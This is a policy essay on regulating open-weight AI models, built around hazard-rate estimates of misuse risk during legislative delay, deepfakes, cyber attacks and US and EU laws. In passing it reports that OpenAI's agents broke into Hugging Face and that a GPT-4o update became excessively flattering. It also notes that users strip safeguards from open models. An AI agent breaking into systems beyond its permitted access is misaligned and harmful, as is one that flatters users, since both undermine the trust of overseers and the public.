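In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period from when a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced AI models until it becomes widely available. During that time, officials know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner accepts most of the case for restricting access to dangerous models. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, that society is not ready, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees with the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop the spread of such models. They would indefinitely track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build technical safeguards into the models.

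Toner objects that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Regulators can keep track of the most advanced models by watching the largest computing clusters. But to stop a novice from engineering smallpox, they have to restrict one fixed ability, and models with that ability will run on smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

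Her premise about cost has some support. Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* (August 2025) that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A supporter of restrictions can reply that making a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory skill, which don't get cheaper at the same rate, so temporarily restricting models might prevent more attacks than the falling cost suggests.

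Toner does support delaying open releases for a time to lengthen the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. She also admits that her approach might fail. The buffer could be too short, the necessary repairs could be too difficult, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave this last problem more weight in June 2026, arguing that restrictions on American models would gain a few months at best. American companies already hide their models' reasoning to stop competitors from copying it, yet their lead over Chinese developers has not grown. Chinese developers have made real improvements of their own, and once one company has shown that something is possible, others can aim for it. People also keep improving the software they build around a released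 model, so its abilities can grow for years after it is too late to block the release. There may then be no buffer for some dangers, because the capability would first appear in a model that everyone already has.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, are more favourable to restricting access, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. A delay holds up useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model, and divides the world into those who have access and those who do not. They also warn that a delay achieves nothing unless governments use the time well. They compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Too few elderly people had been vaccinated by the time it ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

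The deepfake delay is discouraging here because it is counted from the first publicised abuse. A buffer ends before the abuse starts, so a government that waits for victims before it begins will have used up the buffer.

### A worked example of the delay

We can estimate the cost of waiting with the same kind of hazard rate that described the spread of state laws. The event is now a mass-casualty attack that would not have happened without a released model. Let the rate be r0 when the model comes out, and let it multiply by g every year:

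r(t) = r0 · g^t

To get the chance of at least one attack during a delay of L years, divide the delay into short stretches and multiply together the chances of getting through each one safely. As the stretches get shorter, the answer approaches

P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(t) dt)

with the integral running from 0 to L. For a constant rate the integral is just r0 · L. For a changing rate it is

r0 · (g^L − 1) / ln g

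All the inputs below are invented, so the results are not forecasts. I assume r0 is 1 per cent a year and compare delays of 33 months (the time from Stable Diffusion's release to the creation of the federal crime), 89 months (the full American lag) and 11 months (a third of the 33-month delay, to represent a government that moves quickly).

A delay of 89 months makes L 7.42 years. If the rate grows by half each year, g^L is 1.5^7.42, or about 20.2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by ln 1.5 gives 47.4, and multiplying by 1 per cent gives 0.474. The chance of an attack is 1 − exp(−0.474), or 38 per cent.

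| How the hazard changes | 11 months | 33 months | 89 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30% a year | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Stays constant | 0.9% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Grows by half each year | 1.1% | 5% | 38% |
| Doubles each year | 1.3% | 8% | 91% |

The result depends mainly on the growth rate. After 11 months the four rows are close together, so a government that acts that quickly does not need to know which one is right. After 89 months they range from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. A long delay is harmful partly because the outcome then depends on a growth rate that nobody can measure.

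The starting rate, r0, also affects the results, but more predictably. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the 38 per cent figure would fall to about 5 per cent, and most of the others would fall to roughly a tenth of their current values.

When the hazard grows over time, the last months of a delay are the most dangerous. In the third row, the final 19 of the 89 months contribute as much hazard as the first 70. A government that finished 19 months sooner would cut the chance of an attack from 38 per cent to about 21 per cent. Grace periods come at the end of a delay, and the one for the American platform duty lasted 12 months.

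Suppose the attack would kill 10,000 people, which is another invented figure. If the hazard grows by half each year and we count only the first attack, a delay of 11 months would lead to an average of about 110 deaths, 33 months to about 490, and 89 months to about 3,800. In most of the imagined scenarios behind these averages, nobody dies. The calculation also leaves out what would be lost by acting early, such as useful research that people would have done with the model.

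If officials start work when a capability first appears in a closed model, and open models catch up B months later, this buffer cuts the public's exposure from L months to L − B. With a seven-month buffer, the 11-month delay leaves four months of exposure, and the third row's chance of an attack falls from 1.1 per cent to 0.4. The 89-month delay leaves 82 months, and the chance falls from 38 per cent to 31. The buffer therefore removes about two-thirds of the risk for a government that takes 11 months to act, and less than a fifth for one that takes 89.

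The hazard could grow by half each year without any one release raising it much. If developers published one notable model a month, and each raised the hazard by 3.4 per cent, it would grow by half over the year. Every developer could then truthfully report that its own model had added very little, which is the problem Özcan and colleagues see in the test that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

The hazard could also fall, because defenders use AI models as well and any piece of software has a finite number of exposed flaws. A fall is more plausible for hacking than for biology, since a company can send out a software fix in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

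### Copies that stay in circulation

The calculation so far assumes that the hazard ends when the rule takes effect, which is reasonable for a closed model because its developer can switch it off. Casper and colleagues contrast two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

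Casper and colleagues also report that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of open language models, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, even though possessing it is illegal in most countries. Criminal law evidently does not come close to eliminating the hazard.

Let s be that surviving fraction. If a rule takes effect after L years and we look ahead H years in total, the chance of at least one attack is

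P = 1 − exp(−[∫ r(t) dt from 0 to L + s · ∫ r(t) dt from L to H])

The next table covers ten years, with the hazard starting at 1 per cent and growing by half each year. Without any rule, the chance of an attack over the ten years would be 75 per cent. The last column instead assumes that the rule stops new dangerous releases but copies already released remain available, so the hazard stays at the level it had reached when the rule took effect.

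| Rule takes effect after | Rule ends the hazard | Half the hazard survives and keeps growing | Rule only stops the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 1% | 51% | 13% |
| 33 months | 5% | 52% | 24% |
| 89 months | 38% | 61% | 63% |

If half the hazard remains after the rule and keeps growing, acting after 11 months instead of 89 lowers the ten-year chance only from 61 to 51 per cent, because the rule comes after the release in both cases. If the rule stops the growth, acting 78 months sooner lowers the chance from 63 to 13 per cent.

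The choice between those two columns depends on why the danger grows. If it grows mainly because models improve, a rule on new releases can work even though the old copies survive. The rule will work less well if the danger grows mainly because people learn to do more with the copies they have, as Kapoor expects. The evidence from deepfakes is mixed. People on 4chan were still using Stable Diffusion in 2026, but they made most of their videos with the newer Wan, so a rule that stopped new releases would probably have prevented some of the later abuse.

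Old copies of a model should lose some of their value to hackers as companies fix the flaws those copies can find. But many hospitals and water utilities rarely update their systems, and Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about organisations like these. It is harder to see why an old copy would become less useful for a biological attack, because if it could explain how to make a pathogen in 2027, the explanation would still be correct in 2035.

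### Harm that teaches and harm that gives no warning

Because sexual deepfakes harmed one victim at a time, in public, much of the harm done during the delay also gave lawmakers more cases to learn from each year.

Lawmakers would learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare mass-casualty attack until one happened. In the example above, where the hazard starts at 1 per cent and grows by half each year, it would take more than eight years for an attack to become more likely than not. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that released models add no danger and that they add this growing hazard. After 33 months without an attack, the official's estimate of the probability that the models add the hazard should fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. After 89 months without one, it should still be 38 per cent.

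This supports the warning in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". The absence is some evidence of safety, but very weak evidence when the feared event is rare. Those who oppose early rules can fairly object that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any technology, because waiting can never rule out a small chance of disaster. Answering them requires tests of what the models can do, since the historical record will not settle the question in time.

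Governments would probably act quickly after a deadly attack, as they did after the sarin and anthrax attacks, but that could only prevent later attacks. It would not change the percentages in the two tables, which give the chance of a first attack. Acting only after the first case hardly mattered with deepfakes, because no single image did a large share of the total harm, but a single event involving a pathogen could cause most of the harm over a whole century.

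Cyber crime lies between these cases. Suppose that released models caused ten serious incidents a year, again an invented number. At least one incident would be almost certain during any of the delays, so the expected number is more useful. At a constant rate, delays of 11, 33 and 89 months would allow about 9, 28 and 74 incidents. If the rate grew by half each year, they would allow about 11, 51 and 474. But an official would not wait long for evidence, since the chance of three months passing without an incident would be only 8 per cent.

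Something like this may already be happening. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. People began to call October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical software flaws came to light that month.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, has wavered on how serious their cyber risks are. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he quotes his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little had changed. After Black October he stood by most of this, but he was nervous about it and doubted that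 "fine" was the right word for the expensive upheaval he now expected.

His premise that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos is uncertain. Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counted back from the October article, that means March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, at least a month before the article, it means a date before Mythos existed. If the second count is right, the calm that Lambert described in September came before the open release of a model as capable as Mythos.

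His claim that a working attack is only one step towards harm is better supported. In October Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. Each extra step lowers the risk and gives defenders another chance to stop the attack, which is one reason the many published flaws have not yet led to many disasters.

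Lawmakers can learn from these incidents only if investigators can tell what caused them. A record of a software flaw shows where the flaw was, but often not which model, if any, found it. A sharp rise in such records could also come from defenders using the same tools to repair their own software.

Cyber attacks could give some warning about biological ones, because both kinds of attacker can use the same general models. If hackers are seen using open models that developers cannot withdraw, legislators will have learned something about release in general without waiting for a pathogen. But a few years in which companies patch their software and recover from each break-in might also mislead legislators into thinking that society adapts well to released models, when nobody can protect a population against a new disease in a matter of days.

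## Rules written before the harm arrives

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release, so governments gain more by acting early on open weights than on most technologies. They can shorten all three stages of the delay in advance by making developers look for dangers before anyone is harmed, giving officials powers that are ready to use, and requiring safeguards before release. California's law on catastrophic AI risks took effect in January 2026, before any publicly known mass-casualty attack in which an AI model was used, so its lag is negative. But most of these early rules apply to the company that trained a model, and they do much less about copies on other people's computers.

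### Duties to test and report

Officials had little data on deepfakes until long after the abuse began. A duty to test AI models and report incidents lets them get evidence sooner, without waiting for victims to come forward.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by that date. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also apply the label to models below that threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to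 fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on AI safety, is meant to override all three state laws, according to a summary from the Office of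 Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Law | Binds from | Developer that publishes weights | Developer abroad | Person who modifies a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Covered, with less paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Covered only after very heavy retraining |
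| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Covered above 10^26 calculations | Covered on paper, hard to enforce | Almost never covered |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Covered above 10^26 calculations | Covered on paper, hard to enforce | Almost never covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Covered above 10^26 calculations | Covered on paper, hard to enforce | Almost never covered |

All four therefore apply to a developer that publishes weights, but the duty to report incidents is much less useful once the weights are out. The developer may then first learn of an attack from the news. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor misuse afterwards.

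The EU has the most power over foreign developers because it can order a company to withdraw a model from its market. That would remove the official download page but not the copies that others have made. A developer can also ban use of the model in the EU in its licence, which shifts the legal duties to companies that build the model into their products there. An American state can sue a Chinese laboratory, but it would struggle to collect a fine if the laboratory had no American business.

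The rules are weakest on people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is partly sensible, because thousands of students and small companies adjust open models for ordinary purposes and could not write safety reports. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an altered model in an attack.

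Thresholds based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Developers need less computing power each year to reach any fixed level of ability, which is why Helen Toner objects to controls on the spread of models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below it over time. The EU's power to add models individually is a better design, if officials use it in time.

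None of these laws would have given early warning of sexual deepfakes. Training Stable Diffusion took far less computing power than any of the laws' thresholds, and the deepfakes harmed people one at a time. Laws like these can give early warning only of the kinds of harm that legislators have thought to list.

### Emergency bans on new drugs

Legislators can save time by describing a harm instead of a technology. Virginia's 2019 law covered images altered to show a recognisable person, whatever the software, so it didn't need rewriting when image generators replaced face swaps. A technical definition can fail quickly. For example, Congress's ban on synthesising smallpox arguably covered the virus in the vaccine. But an offence defined by its harm mostly helps after someone has committed it. To stop a dangerous product early, officials need a power they can use as soon as a stated condition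 is met.

The United States has had such a power over drugs since 1984. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily place a new substance in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, if it finds this necessary to prevent an imminent hazard to public safety. A permanent listing requires a scientific and medical evaluation by the health department and an analysis of eight factors. For a temporary listing, the DEA considers only three: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. It must give at least 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years, with a possible third, while officials complete the normal procedure. Until 2012 it lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. The Supreme Court upheld the power in 1991, in a case brought by people charged under a temporary listing.

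The power greatly shortened lawmaking but not the time it took to notice a problem. In late 2008, American officials found smoking mixtures laced with synthetic cannabinoids, sold under names such as Spice. The DEA took about two years to announce a plan to ban five of the chemicals, in November 2010, and another three months to ban them, in March 2011.

The makers soon switched to similar chemicals that the order did not name, and the DEA had to issue new orders in 2013 and 2014. Congress had tried to close this gap in 1986 with a law that treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it is substantially similar to one in structure and effect and the seller intends it for human consumption. But sellers printed "not for human consumption" on the packets, and prosecutors had to argue chemical similarity in each case.

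In February 2018 the DEA tried a broader approach with fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Only 39 days after giving notice, it banned every substance that a chemist could make through certain changes to the fentanyl molecule, including substances that nobody had yet made. The ban worked against new variants, which became much rarer in police seizures, but it had little visible effect on the wider harm. Fentanyl itself, already illegal outside medicine, remained widely available, and some suppliers turned to nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids. Deaths from synthetic opioids continued to rise for several years.

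The temporary ban was due to end in February 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent only in July 2025, 89 months after it began. The American delay over deepfakes happened to last 89 months too. Scientists objected throughout because the ban covered substances that might be harmless or medically useful, and research on Schedule I drugs requires a special registration.

### An emergency order for an AI model

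The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a similar power over AI. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition uses much the same casualty and dollar figures as California's. A provisional order could take effect immediately and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

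The FRONTIER Act deals with the AI equivalent of altering a banned drug's molecule. Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers versions of the model that someone makes by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But while a drug ban makes possession illegal for everyone, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the model could continue to use and alter it. A website that kept hosting the file after learning of the order might count as acting with the developer, but a court would have to decide.

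The order would therefore be much more useful before release. The bill treats releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer that opened up a closed model would have to publish a new report. But the developer could publish it on the same day as the weights, and officials would then read about the danger when people were already downloading the model. A waiting period of even 30 days, as in drug scheduling, would give officials time to issue an order, and it would be short compared with the months developers spend training a model.

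The meaning of "imminent" matters for the same reason. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. A late order might still come in time to prevent harm from a closed model, but with open weights the risk may not look imminent until someone is already using a copy.

The bill also addresses the argument that each new release adds little danger. It excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not easily excuse its release by pointing to a rival's open model. There is still a possible loophole, because another clause covers only help with weapons that "is not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public.

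The AI Kill Switch Act, the July bill that Baeza Garcia reported after the break-in at Hugging Face, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Developers cannot shut down models whose weights they have published, so unless the bill makes an exception for open models, it would in effect ban open releases of the models it covers.

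### Safeguards before release

A ban on publishing weights is the simplest way to keep dangerous copies out of circulation, but it would also end the legitimate uses of open models. A narrower rule would require developers to make a model less useful for abuse before they publish it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that doing so makes a meaningful difference. They say that developers who train realistic video models on poorly filtered data, add few safeguards and publish the weights foreseeably contribute to sexual deepfakes.

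To find out which models people used, they took ten popular families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They counted search results for each name in three ordinary and three sexual forums on Reddit. They did the same for models on Civitai, the most popular website for sharing sexual variants of AI models, and on an archive of it. The table shows each family's percentage of the results.

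| Model family | Reddit, ordinary | Reddit, sexual | Civitai and archive, ordinary | Civitai and archive, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16 | 40 | 41 | 62 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24 | 46 | 9 | 8 |
| HunyuanVideo | 9 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| LTX-Video | 11 | Under 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Other six families | 41 | 8 | 24 | 9 |

Four model families made up more than 90 per cent of the sexual results in both places, and Wan alone accounted for 94 per cent of sexual videos on Civitai. The study describes all four as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan had a larger share of sexual than of ordinary results on every measure. The other three each did so on only one. The counts cover all sexual content, including depictions of invented people and consenting adults, so they measure deepfakes only indirectly.

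It is harder to show that safeguards explain the differences, because people may have preferred the better models. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for all ten families and found almost nothing about preventing abuse. None of the reports mentioned training a model to resist sexual uses, releasing it in stages or testing it after a hostile user had retrained it. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. Developers whose models were seldom used for sexual content reported hardly more safeguards than those whose models were popular for it. Alibaba, whose Wan models led the market for sexual content, was one of the few to mention filtering its training data.

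Stable Diffusion is better evidence because Stability AI changed its approach twice. The 1.x versions, released in 2022, were trained on web data that included pornography. Stability AI filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released that November. It appears to have gone back to unfiltered data for its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023. Searches of Civitai for three sexual terms returned more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models, 128 for the 2.x models and more than 300,000 for SDXL. Users complained in forums that 2.0 was no good for sexual images.

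Not all of that drop came from making sexual images harder to produce. Civitai had 37,075 variants of the 1.x models tagged as sexual and 186 of the 2.x models. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell from 0.49 to 0.20, which implies that other variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 900. Most people abandoned the 2.x models. Some left because of the filter, but others may have disliked changes to the design or the loss of familiar artists' styles. Anyone could still go back to the 1.x models.

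The usual argument against safeguards is that one careful company achieves little if a careless one has already published a similar model. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles deter casual users, and they compare deepfakes to digital piracy. Research on piracy found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined users could still find them. The comparison is reasonable for sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. It is much less reassuring for bioterrorism, because an attacker would probably keep trying after a failed search.

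Websites that distribute models can add obstacles too, but they need to coordinate. In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, which left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

Casper and colleagues describe a filter for language models' training data that took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Users can undo any known safeguard with enough retraining, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

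Safety measures on a closed model do not rule out later abuse either. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that xAI's closed video generator accounted for a smaller share of sexual discussions on Reddit than of ordinary ones. A month later, users of Grok's image editor began the largest known wave of sexual deepfakes. Past use of a product was a poor predictor of what would happen when its owner made abuse easier.

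### Making early rules take effect

Arkansas's Act 827, passed in April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against this. The law applies regardless of the company's size, the computing power it used, or whether it still controls the model, a point Minnesota's ban leaves unclear. It could therefore apply to a developer that published its weights with no protection. But the state can act only after someone has misused the model, and "reasonable" is vague enough to leave careful developers unsure whether they comply.

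Grace periods can also use up the time saved by passing a law early, as they did with the American requirement that platforms remove deepfakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans, and large developers would have a year from the act's passage to publish their plans. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the plans would not be due until December 2027. If the recent gap between open and closed models holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear months before that. The emergency powers do not depend on the plans, so they could help sooner.

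The regulator would also need staff. The bill would charge large developers fees, but only to pay for a register of companies. It would move much of the inspection work to government-licensed private verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it access to their records. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk. This could put experts to work sooner than a new agency could recruit them. But a verifier that depends on a few rich clients might hesitate to criticise them, so the government's power to revoke its licence matters.

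### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The argument about open models became urgent within a few days in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights on 16 July. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training its own model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that more than 200 startups wrote to the administration the same day to oppose a ban.

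Larger companies followed with a letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. It argues that open weights let hospitals, factories and universities choose cheaper models, control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counts 32 signatories on the first day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft, which organised the letter, closed the list after more than 270 had signed.

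The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that closed models can fail as well. This argument is more persuasive for hacking than for biology, where defenders cannot respond as quickly. The letter opposes bans but says much less about whether companies should have to test a model before publishing it.

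Many signatories would profit from open models. Wider use of them sells more of Nvidia's chips (Shepard, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that Meta has used open models to undercut rivals, and that OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban but supports mandatory safety tests, controls on chips and action against distillation. The newspaper says these measures would favour companies that already have the most computing power.

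*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the fullest case that restrictions would target the wrong conduct. The government accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and neither alleged offence involved publishing weights. Companies that sell access to models can spot mass copying far earlier than a regulator can. A ban would also protect a few American firms from competition, and might not survive in court. American export rules generally do not cover freely published software, and the main sanctions law exempts informational material. Adding a company to the Entity List limits exports to that company, but would not stop an American from downloading its model.

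Stout is probably right about distillation, but his remedy does not help when someone runs a published model at home, because no company has an account to monitor. His legal points make it more important for developers to act early. But if the government cannot easily stop people from downloading a foreign model, American rules on release may gain little more than the few months Sayash Kapoor expects from them.

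The concern about large firms' advantage is easier to address. The FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on the richest companies, and Kamachee and colleagues, who favour safeguards, also warn that staged release could be harder for academics and small developers than for large ones. But exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties means that a small, efficient laboratory could publish a dangerous model with few checks.

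The bill has moved slowly. It went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by 9 September. In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, Saxena reported. But in November, Trahan was reworking the text.

A major dispute is over whether the bill should override state law. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, but would leave them free to regulate how people use AI. One national rule would be simpler for developers. But California's requirements are already in force, and the federal safety plans would not be due until a year after the act passed. If the limits on states took effect immediately, the country would temporarily have fewer binding rules than before.
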